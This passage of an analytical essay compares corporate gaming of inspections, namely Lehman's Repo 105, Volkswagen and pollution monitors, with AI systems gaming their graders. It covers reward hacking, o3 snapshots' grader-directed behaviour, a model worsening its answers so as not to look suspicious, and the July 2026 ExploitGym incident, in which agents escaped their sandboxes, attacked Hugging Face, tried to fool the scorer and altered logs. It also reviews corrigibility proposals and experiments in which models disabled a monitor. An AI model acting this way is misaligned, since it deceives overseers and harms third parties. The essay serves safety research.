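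Lehman relied increasingly on a transaction called Repo 105. In an ordinary repo, a bank hands over securities in return for cash and agrees to buy them back soon. This is a loan, so the securities stay in the bank's accounts along with the debt. In a Repo 105 transaction, Lehman handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash and recorded this as a sale instead of a loan. It then used the cash to pay off other debts. Both its assets and its debts appeared to shrink, usually for seven to ten days, until it borrowed money again and bought the securities back.

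For example, a bank with $10 billion of capital and $180 billion of net assets has a leverage of 18. If it moves $20 billion of securities out of its accounts just before the quarter ends and repays debts with the cash, it can report a leverage of 16. A week later the ratio is 18 again. (This ignores the extra collateral.)

Lehman went bankrupt in 2008, and Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, worked out the effect on its published figures.

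| End of quarter | Securities removed | Reported net leverage | Net leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman's auditor usually treated a change of 0.1 in this ratio as material, meaning large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. These changes were 17 to 19 times that size.

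Internal daily balance sheets show that Lehman's use of Repo 105 rose at the end of the quarter and fell soon after. Lehman had $23.6 billion of securities in Repo 105 on 13 February 2008, $40.0 billion on 28 February and $49.1 billion on 29 February, the last day of the quarter. By 14 March it had $12.75 billion. When a target was in danger, one manager wrote "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it" about these transactions, which cost more than ordinary repos.

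Some executives worried about how the spikes would look. Lehman adopted guidelines to keep the amount during a month at around 80 per cent of the month-end figure, and the month-end figure at no more than 120 per cent of the daily average. A former financial controller told Valukas that the guidelines were meant to make sure the transactions had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas could find no reason for them except to keep the transactions inconspicuous. Lehman didn't follow them. On 30 April 2008 it had about $24.7 billion in Repo 105, less than half the figure a month later.

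Regulators, rating agencies and Lehman's board did not know about the practice, and even a careful reader of the published accounts could not have discovered it. Valukas exposed it with internal records, emails and interviews that became available after the bankruptcy. He concluded that the evidence was enough to support a claim that Lehman's accounts were misleading because it had not disclosed the transactions, but he did not decide whether recording them as sales broke the accounting rules.

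### How much did they cancel?

None of these organisations came close to cancelling all the effects of its actions. Anyone with the right equipment could measure the emissions from Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads. Satellites could detect the particles released on unmonitored days, and Lehman's own ledgers recorded the securities coming back.

The firms also generally did not need to falsify an instrument. The Volkswagens really did emit little NOx in the laboratory, and the air around the monitors was cleaner on the sixth day. Lehman's ratio was closer to a false reading, because the published figure left out an obligation to buy the securities back.

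Firms mostly did as little as the measurement required. Volkswagen limited NOx during emissions tests but not in ordinary driving, because its supervisors thought they could not sell a car that kept NOx low on every road. Polluters made their largest cuts when a county was near or over the limit, and Lehman made its largest transfers as pressure to reduce leverage grew. A monitor with limited resources might therefore look most closely at readings that barely pass.

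The cases are much weaker evidence about a successor that keeps a long list of quantities unchanged all the time. A carmaker that kept NOx below the limit in all conditions would have been obeying the law. A successor could have a reason to keep every listed quantity unchanged if its gains lay outside the list. These firms had no such reason, and we can't tell from their behaviour whether they could have done it.

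### Would a less predictable inspection have worked?

Surprise would have helped in different ways in the three cases. The theory of secret random checks applies most directly to air pollution, where polluters responded to the monitoring dates. Zou thought random dates would be difficult because staff have to collect filters and analyse them in a laboratory. If the agency drew up a random calendar in advance to make this easier, local governments might leak it to polluters.

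More frequent sampling is a simpler remedy. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and not statistically significant. But Zou found a significant response at the ones far from any daily monitor, so doubling the frequency probably doesn't remove the problem completely.

Volkswagen's software responded to the conditions of the emissions test, so the cars would have passed the same test even on a surprise date. Regulators had to change the conditions, and a week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would start screening for such software. AI systems that behave differently when tested pose a similar problem.

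Measuring on a surprise date would have revealed only about half of the gap at Lehman. The May figures imply that each $28 billion of Repo 105 lowered the ratio by about one point, so the $24.7 billion outstanding on 30 April, in the middle of the quarter, would still have lowered it by roughly 0.9 points. To find the rest, an inspector would have had to ask about something other than the ratio, such as how much Lehman had promised to buy back.

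Adding more pollutants to the laboratory test would not necessarily have helped either, since the cars might have passed on those too. Thompson and colleagues also measured carbon monoxide and unburnt hydrocarbons on the road, and these were generally well below their limits, even in the vehicles with the worst NOx emissions. Measuring NOx, which the laboratory test already covered, exposed Volkswagen when it was done on the road, where the software did not detect a test.

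Another advantage of the outside measurements was that nobody yet had a reason to manipulate them, because no county faced a penalty for what the satellite recorded. If the EPA began to enforce its limits with a satellite that passes at 10:30 every morning, some polluters might delay their emissions until after it had passed. Polluters also left alone the readings at sites that measured pollutants with no legal limit, which suggests that penalties prompt the manipulation. It may therefore be worth keeping some measurements that carry no automatic penalty and using them only to check the others.

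Outside measurement was also slow. Volkswagen's scheme lasted about nine years. Lehman introduced Repo 105 in about 2001, and the examiner's report came out in 2010, too late for anyone who had relied on the accounts. Zou's satellite data began in 2001, but the paper did not appear until 2021. Delays like these would matter much more if the hidden change were irreversible.

### The cases nobody has found

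We can count only the schemes that somebody discovered, and thorough schemes are harder to discover than crude ones. Suppose firms run 100 schemes, 90 crude and 10 thorough. If investigators find half of the crude schemes but only 1 per cent of the thorough ones, they will find about 45 crude schemes and probably no thorough ones. The record would look much the same if no thorough schemes existed, so not knowing of any firm that cancelled every trace is very weak evidence that no firm has done so.

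The same problem affects the size of the gaps. Famous cases tend to involve large gaps because those attract investigators, so we shouldn't treat a factor of 40 as typical of firms under inspection. Volkswagen and Lehman also had emails on record and employees who could describe what had happened, and a scheme involving fewer people would have had fewer witnesses.

Zou's study avoids part of this difficulty. It covers all the sites on the one-in-six schedule rather than only places already under suspicion, so it could find an average gap as small as 1.6 per cent. As Zou points out, such responses are usually hard to detect because nobody has an independent measurement of what happens when the monitor is off. The satellite happened to provide one for airborne particles.

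## What have AI systems done when they were scored on a measured quantity?

AI systems have often scored well on a measure without doing what their designers wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the score is a reward. The disciple Armstrong feared in 2012 would also have to tell measured conditions from unmeasured ones, act as another agent's creation, and cancel its side effects. There is good evidence that AI systems game their scores and that some behave differently when tested. Since July 2026 there has also been a large, well-documented case of agents working through one another. There is much weaker evidence that AI systems cancel their side effects.

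### Do they behave differently under test?

One of the clearest early cases involves programs that could not plan. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve software by copying it with random changes and keeping the more successful copies. In one account, Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. The programs could copy themselves faster by performing certain tasks. To study their resistance to harmful mutations separately, Ofria tried to stop their copying rate from improving.

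Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level at first, as he expected, but later they began to rise. Ofria had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test, so any mutant that stopped copying when it received those inputs survived, however fast it was elsewhere. Eventually the population consisted of organisms that copied themselves quickly in their normal environment and appeared dead in the test.

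Ofria then made the test inputs as random as the normal ones, so that the organisms could no longer tell the two environments apart. This helped, but copying rates kept improving because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50 per cent chance of looking slow in a single test. Ten tests would reduce that chance to about one in a thousand, but an organism that performed the task a tenth of the time would still have about a 35 per cent chance of looking slow in all ten, though it would gain less speed. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each family line as the organisms ran, and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

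This set-up is close to an impact penalty that covers only one quantity. Ofria's system penalized any rise in the measured rate, and evolution produced organisms whose measured rate stayed low while their true rate climbed. Nothing in the system intended to deceive him. A search that keeps whatever passes a test will also keep things that pass for the wrong reason, so this problem can arise long before anyone builds a machine that makes its own plans. The remedy is to measure the same quantity outside the test, as when measurements of the same pollutant in normal driving exposed Volkswagen.

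Language models, unlike the organisms, can reason about whether somebody is testing them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of this from situations where users want one thing and the grader, the automated process that scores a model's output, rewards another. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 likewise treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code in the style that users preferred. The researchers selected these transcripts by hand, so they are evidence that such reasoning occurs, but not of how often.

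They also report that, on tests designed to bring out this behaviour, two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in its training, wrote out reasoning about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. The snapshots took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model aimed its actions at the grader without writing any reasoning about it, and a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed those cases.

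Anthropic has also looked for signs of grader awareness in its models' internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8 found them in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguished tasks that were easy to cheat on from tasks that were harder to cheat on, and that this distinction grew during training. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it means the model was using that representation to earn reward.

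### Aiming at the score

Many older cases of specification gaming are very direct. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. Researchers used it to repair a program that sorted numbers badly, and their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which the tests did not count as out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the researchers had written the test, it and all the other candidates then received perfect scores.

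In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth. Similarly, the image-translation network that hid details of its photographs in street maps was scored on how well it reconstructed the photographs, not on whether the maps contained hidden data.

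People caught these failures by looking at something other than the score, such as the repaired program or the position of the hand. These cases don't establish whether a system is pursuing the score itself or has only picked up a habit that scores well. The difference matters if a monitor changes what it measures, because a system that pursues the score would adjust to the new measure, while a habit would stay the same.

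To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behaviour changed too. They trained the model further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, written as though a false claim were true. If they had simply stated the claim in the prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved it or recognised a test. The documents described only what the grader and other parties wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the model could not just imitate what it read.

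The early attempts failed when a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was given documents stating that European law favoured a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, so it adopted the style. Similarly, a model that follows a grader's preference might be trying to help users, assuming that they want whatever the grader rewards.

The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. They made two copies of a model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature f, such as double quotation marks in code, and the other party prefers the alternative. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

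gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where R is the rate at which a copy uses f, G is the grader and D is the other party. If a model ignores both parties, the gap is zero. A positive gap means that it sides with the grader. To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for each of them.

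They then applied it to snapshots from a training run that aimed to make o3 more capable and included no safety training. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns reward. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader trended upward during training, more strongly in some evaluations than in others. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

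Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also made the model choose between honesty and finishing a task. The model had made an explicit promise to a supervisor and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| Snapshot | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
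| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, OpenAI's leadership was said to want the opposite of what the grader rewarded. Changing the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by about 68 in the late one. Each percentage comes from around 300 trials.

The late snapshot broke its promises about 87 per cent of the time even before it read any documents, so that figure is not a rise above normal. In the early snapshot, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty. Comparing the columns is therefore more informative than reading any single figure. The snapshots also differ from the model OpenAI released, which had safety training.

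Learning to cheat on tests seems to strengthen the same tendency. The average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained in reward hacking.

Højmark and colleagues expect this tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning. Training on many kinds of task favours working out what the grader checks, because that helps with nearly all of them, while a rule such as "write short functions" helps with only one kind. Training also has no obvious way to remove the tendency, because a model that correctly predicts what its grader checks gets as much reward as one that does what its designers intend. Adding more varied tasks would not necessarily make their rewards differ.

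These results suggest that a heavily trained model might treat a penalty on a list of quantities as one more part of the score, and satisfy it in whatever way the grader accepts. More encouragingly, the late snapshot kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Its conduct followed the measurement closely in both directions, so a monitor that measured the right thing, everywhere and all the time, would have had considerable influence over it.

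### What happened in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards off, in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Many got out. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

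About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. In their written reasoning, they said that the board's research into cheating would be broadly useful and that they were generally inclined to help their peers.

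Many of these agents had impossible tasks. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved. Those made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join. An evaluation with no impossible tasks might have produced far less of this behaviour, though OpenAI says it is difficult to guarantee that every task in a large training run has a proper solution.

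Within hours, the agents could produce the expected answer to any task without solving it. They did not simply submit these answers, because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. METR found they spent most of the next two days looking for a general way to fool this second check. OpenAI had never switched such a check on, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

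OpenAI and METR differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already sure that their tasks had no solution. METR's explanation seems to fit better with the agents' earlier projects, most of which concerned the scorer. In both accounts, the agents were trying to get a score without doing the task.

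One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of these assignments. The investigators followed 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

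Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempts at the task, so that the others could learn something about the scorer. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little of their budget left and persuade them to volunteer. This is a problem for any scheme that restrains each agent by penalizing its own score, because a penalty deters an agent less if it is willing to give up its score for the group.

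On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared store. They used it to regain administrator access to a server that OpenAI's research systems relied on. OpenAI points out that they did not need to maintain their own access, since they could create new credentials at any time. An investigator who looked only for agents giving orders to other agents would have found no link between the two groups.

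The incident shows that agents can divide up a project and leave useful results for strangers without being told to. But none of them built a successor in Armstrong's sense. OpenAI launched these agents, and they found one another. The coordinator inherited its role from the agent that had founded the board. METR describes this as designating a successor, but the founder passed on its notes and did not design the agent that received them.

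OpenAI's later review suggests that training had encouraged some of this. In one of the main model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. Cheating also rose. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes the habit spread to unapproved channels. In some training tasks, agents earned reward after using these channels, which reinforced their use.

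These were research conditions, and the main model was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. In preliminary tests after the incident, giving agents the instructions and surrounding software that customers use cut their tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for ordinary products, but less informative about a system that had learned to behave well whenever those instructions were present.

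### Did any of them cancel their side effects?

The clearest example of cancelling is still Krakovna and colleagues' simulated agent, which put the vase back on the conveyor belt. In most cases outside that simulation, the reading stayed acceptable and the system did nothing about its other effects.

In a small example from GenProg, researchers limited how much processor time each candidate program could use, to prevent programs from running out of control. Lehman and colleagues report that some candidates evolved to sleep forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so these candidates stayed within the limit even though they never finished.

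Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite, describes a more deliberate case. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then made its solution worse on purpose before submitting it, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is close to cancelling, because using the answers would have changed the model's score, and the model moved the score back towards what a monitor would expect. However, it did this for only one number, which it completely controlled.

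Agents in the July incident tried to alter the record of their own actions. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents were clearly interested in doing this, and that at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, contained altered entries. All the alterations it found were small tests, but it warned that more skilful ones would have been harder to detect, and that it had relied on often unreliable AI tools to search so much material. OpenAI says in its report that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's findings unless OpenAI meant different records from the transcripts METR read.

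In both cases the agents tampered only with the readings they thought the scorer would use. They discussed the deception openly in their written reasoning. Both investigations found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but found little or no sign that they were trying to fool people. Similarly, firms under inspection changed only the things the inspector measured.

The agents' other side effects were large, and nothing offset them. On 27 June, during an earlier round of the same evaluation, a security tool alerted OpenAI that agents were scanning its internal network. Staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, agents used a shared server so heavily that it became unavailable. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, made some repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new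 message board. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

This is almost the reverse of the problem Armstrong described. Several quantities OpenAI was monitoring did change, some dramatically, but the people who received the readings did not realise what they meant. A successor that kept every reading unchanged would have to be much more careful than these agents were. But monitoring can fail against less careful agents too, if the people who receive an alarm treat it as a technical fault.

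The table shows which of the four elements each main case has. No case has all four. Only one of these agents cancelled a real effect to escape an impact penalty, and it worked alone on a small grid.

| Case | Behaved differently when measured | Acted on the measurement instead of the task | Worked through other agents | Cancelled its side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofria's digital organisms | Yes | Yes | No | No, but kept the test reading low |
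| GenProg's program repairs | No | Yes | No | No |
| Robot hand (2017) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Vase agent (Krakovna and colleagues) | No | Yes, it undid the rescue to lower its penalty | No | Yes |
| o3 snapshots (Højmark and colleagues) | Not tested directly | Yes, increasingly during training | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude Mythos's worsened answer | Yes, it allowed for a possible check | Yes | No | Partly, for one score |
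| OpenAI's agents (July 2026) | Partly, they hid only what they thought the scorer read | Yes | Yes, on a large scale | No, but some altered records |

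## Can an agent be made to build only successors that keep its limits?

Researchers have designed agents that would build only successors that accept shutdown, but their proofs assume either that somebody can already recognise a bad successor or that every successor copies its builder's values. Neither assumption is safe if an agent gains by breaking it. Even a successor that accepts shutdown could change the world greatly while every measured quantity stayed the same, because nobody would know to shut it down.

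### What counts as a successor?

A rule about successors has to specify which of an agent's products it covers. Armstrong's comparison of a programmed robot to a rolling boulder, neither of which can change course, shows why this is difficult (*Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*). A rule that covers only machines that weigh options lets an agent build one that just carries out a plan, while a rule that covers everything an agent sets in motion also covers boulders.

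It is also unclear what counts as building. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recruited agents that OpenAI had already launched, and an agent with money could hire people. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) imagines an AI that runs a car factory and subsidises a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for its cars. If people order the AI to stop making petrol cars, it will probably end the subsidy. But it isn't obvious whether the AI may close the club, or whether it must prevent the members from starting another with their own money.

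Holtman avoids the question by using a mathematical model that treats machines, people and falling apples all as physical processes. This simplifies the proofs, but a designer who wants to penalise unstoppable successors still has to distinguish them from everything else.

### Passing on the off switch

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. The paper also requires any new agents it creates to be corrigible. Otherwise, an agent could obey a shutdown command after handing its work to a machine that ignores such commands.

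The successor also has to obey the right people. The 2026 review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to those with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows anyone's instructions. A successor that took orders only from the agent that built it would be neither, and people could not stop it directly.

Soares and colleagues studied a simplified agent with a shutdown button. It maximises a normal goal U_N until someone presses the button, then a shutdown goal U_S. If the agent expects to score more under one goal than the other, it has a reason to cause or prevent the press. A correction based on an idea of Armstrong's, who was one of the paper's authors, removes this reason. After a press, the agent receives

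U_S + (expected U_N without a press) − (expected U_S with a press)

On average the two U_S terms cancel, so the agent expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button.

This cancellation also removes any reason to build obedient successors. In the paper's example, an agent writes the software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose software that ignores the button is worth 100 points under U_N, while obedient software is worth 99.9 because it takes slightly longer to write. If someone presses the button, the disobedient machinery scores −1,000 under U_S and the obedient machinery scores 0. With the correction, the agent expects −1,000 + 100 + 1,000 = 100 points from the disobedient machinery after a press, but only 0 + 99.9 − 0 = 99.9 from the obedient machinery. It therefore writes the disobedient software, and Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so no matter how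 low the disobedient machinery's U_S score was.

They also considered penalizing the agent for deception, for blocking its shutdown button and for building agents without such buttons. They thought this generally unsatisfactory, because an agent that still wants to deceive its makers will look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. The same argument seems to apply to a penalty on building successors. Designers also can't tell an agent to preserve its shutdown button above everything else, since it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

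### A second assembly line

Holtman tested a similar correction in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory makes ten cars at each step and earns 2 points for each petrol car or 1 for each electric car. When people decide that petrol cars are harmful, they press a button, and the agent then loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can also divert some of its capacity to lobbying to delay the button press.

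Suppose the agent can build a second line, run by a successor that makes only petrol cars. One version of the successor obeys a stop signal from the main agent, and the other never stops. Both cost the same to build.

| Main agent | Which successor does it build? | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes |
| Full correction | Either, as it is indifferent | No |
| Full correction and a minimum score after the press | Stoppable | No |
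| Nine-tenths of the correction | Stoppable | A little |

The uncorrected agent expects to lose points on petrol cars after the press, so it builds the stoppable line but also lobbies to delay the press. The full correction makes it ignore what happens after the press, which removes both motives. Holtman restored the motive to build the stoppable line by adding a penalty of 10,000 points in any situation where an agent with the post-press goal could not earn at least 5 points from then on. An unstoppable line would lose 20 points at every step after the press, while the main line could earn only 10 from electric cars, so building it triggers the penalty. A stoppable line avoids the penalty because it loses 20 points only once, during the one step the signal takes to arrive.

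The repair fails if the second line makes petrol engines instead of whole cars. The post-press goal counts only finished cars, so an unstoppable engine factory doesn't lower an agent's score, and none of these agents has a reason to make it stoppable. This is the problem of the incomplete list again. The successor is harmless by the agent's measure but keeps running after people tell the agent to stop.

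Holtman expected advanced agents to avoid most such cases anyway. An agent that doesn't know which tasks it will face later should prefer successors it can stop and redirect. This seems plausible for an ordinary construction project, but an agent under an impact penalty such as AUP can gain by giving up control of its successor, as Armstrong's grid examples showed. Holtman's expectation is therefore least reliable for agents under such a penalty, which have the strongest reason to build a successor.

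An agent can also become its own unrestricted successor by rewriting its goal. In another simulation, an outsider offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes the correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its new version starts lobbying. With a 10,000-point penalty for changing its goal, the agent refuses until the offer reaches just over 5,000 cars. Holtman warned against raising the penalty much further, because the agent might then build elaborate defences against giant meteorites, and an attacker could extort cars from it with a barely credible threat to change its goal.

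### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) removes an agent's motive to avoid correction by first letting it refuse updates without penalty. Every action comes in two versions, one that accepts any update people send, including new goals and shutdown, and one that refuses it. An agent that can refuse this way has no reason to use resources on cutting wires or deceiving its makers.

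The transformation then changes the goal so that refusing no longer pays. For an action a in state s, the new reward is

Q(s, a with refusal) + δ if the agent accepts updates

where Q is the total reward the agent could expect under its original goal if it refused, and δ is a small bonus. The agent receives this reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards. A shutdown afterwards therefore costs it nothing.

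In this example, adapted from Hudson's with invented route lengths, an agent earns 32 points for reaching a target, less 5 per cent for each step it takes. The direct route takes 10 steps and crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request nine times out of ten. A detour takes 14 steps and passes a button that disables the tile. The bonus is 8.

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
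|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Detour, refuse shutdown | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 15.6 | 23.6 |

If the designers only banned refusal, the agent would take the detour, because 15.6 is more than 1.9. With the transformation, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. In Hudson's grid tests, agents trained with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 per cent of runs in one layout and 92 per cent in another, close to the 90 per cent rate at which the tile sent requests. Agents trained in other ways accepted shutdown in less than 10 per cent of runs.

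To extend this to successors, Hudson calculates the reward as if the agent could also refuse updates on behalf of everything it builds. The agent then loses nothing by making its successors correctable. Hudson also penalizes any action that creates an agent that isn't corrigible or has a reason to build others that aren't. The penalty is larger than the difference between the best and worst values the original goal can assign, so no benefit can outweigh it. If those values run from 0 to 32, for example, a penalty of 33 is enough. Hudson proves that an agent with this goal builds only corrigible successors, which also build only corrigible successors.

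The proof assumes the designers already know which actions create bad successors. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests that, for now, designers could count any action that trains a neural network on a non-corrigible goal as creating a bad successor. This would miss an agent that gave new instructions to an existing network or wrote a simple program, such as the counter that hid a growing quantity in the two-variable example. A list of forbidden actions has much the same weakness as a list of measured quantities, since the agent gains from any action that has the same effect but isn't on the list. Hudson's three experiments did not test the extension to successors.

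### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives in order of importance:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid side effects, as measured by a version of AUP based on the agent's beliefs.
5. Do the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five objectives, with weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a failure on safety. For example, suppose the task score runs from −1 to 1 and the smallest side effect the fourth objective can register is 0.1. If the task has a weight of 1 and side effects have a weight of 21, any registered side effect lowers the total by at least 2.1, while a better task score can raise it by at most 2. Nayebi proved that in a single-round game, an agent that makes the best possible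 choices always asks for approval, tells the truth and causes no registered side effects.

Theorem 3 covers games with many rounds, in which the agent can also use a "spawn" command to start another agent from any code, network weights or prompt. The theorem defines this command so that the new agent always inherits the five objectives. It therefore assumes, rather than proves, that successors obey.

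What the theorem does provide is a limit on failures when the agent has learned its objectives slightly wrongly or plans imperfectly. The probability that it ever acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a registered side effect in T rounds is at most

ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

Here ε combines the errors in learning and planning, C shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rounds count for the agent. If there are no errors, the limit is zero.

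With any errors, the last factor becomes a serious problem, because the proof requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain in later rounds. The agent must therefore care very little about the future. Nayebi puts the highest workable γ at one-third in the most favourable case, but the ranking lowers it further. The margin protecting the fourth objective is at most that objective's own weight, w. The gain from later rounds can reach twice the sum of all the weights, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ). Since the four safety weights add up to more than 4w, w must exceed 8w × γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ is below one-ninth.

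When γ is one-ninth, the last factor is 7,381 after five rounds and about 436 million after ten, and a smaller γ makes it larger. Nayebi suggests limiting the size of the rewards to allow a larger γ. With γ = 0.9, the factor is only about 17 after ten rounds, but it reaches 339,000 after 100. The guarantee is therefore informative only if the task is short or the errors are tiny.

Theorem 3 also bounds the gradual loss of human control, which Nayebi represents on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the agent commits none of the failures above, the upper bound on the probability that this loss ever exceeds 0.9 is 96 per cent after ten rounds.

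### Can anyone check a finished successor?

If somebody altered a successor's objectives, or an agent started one without the official command, an inspector would have to examine the successor directly. Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever break the rules.

The proof uses an agent that runs an arbitrary program P and misbehaves if and only if P finishes. A checker that was right about every agent would therefore reveal whether P finishes. Predicting this for every program is the halting problem, which mathematicians have known since the 1930s to be unsolvable.

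Despite this result, an engineer could still verify some successors, and a counter that goes up by one at each step would be easy to verify. An inspector could therefore approve only designs simple enough to verify. Nayebi thought developers were unlikely to accept this restriction, and instead recommended statistical checks and ways to detect and respond to failures.

A statistical check becomes practical if the inspector checks only the agent's first H steps. The inspector runs the agent in a simulator many times and counts how often it misbehaves. Nayebi calls this case a "decidable island" and defines a safe agent as one with no chance of misbehaving within H steps. But the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated rate of misbehaviour is below a quarter, so an agent that misbehaved in one run in ten would usually pass. An inspector could use a much stricter threshold and more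 runs.

More runs would not show what the agent does after step H. One of the successors in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* is programmed to do nothing for its first two turns and then do as it pleases, so it would pass any number of two-step tests. A longer test would catch this program, but would miss one that waited until the test was over. A successor might also recognise the simulator and behave well there, as some language models do when they suspect a test.

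### Does obedience limit unmeasured effects?

An off switch protects people only if they have a reason to use it. In one of Hudson's experiments, three language models received programming tasks they could pass only by cheating. They knew that another model would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw that they intended to cheat. When they could disable this monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of trials, but in only 1 per cent when their instructions contained the transformed goal.

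The transformed goal did not make the models cheat less. They cheated in 92 per cent of trials with it, compared with 87 per cent when they had the original goal and could disable the monitor. Hudson intended this, since the transformation is supposed to preserve whatever the agent was already trying to do. The arrangement worked because the monitor detected almost all the cheating. If it had tracked only quantities that cheating did not affect, the models would have been just as willing to stop, but nobody would have stopped them. Hudson acknowledges that a corrigible agent can do serious damage before anyone asks it to stop, and suggests adding incentives for caution such as AUP.

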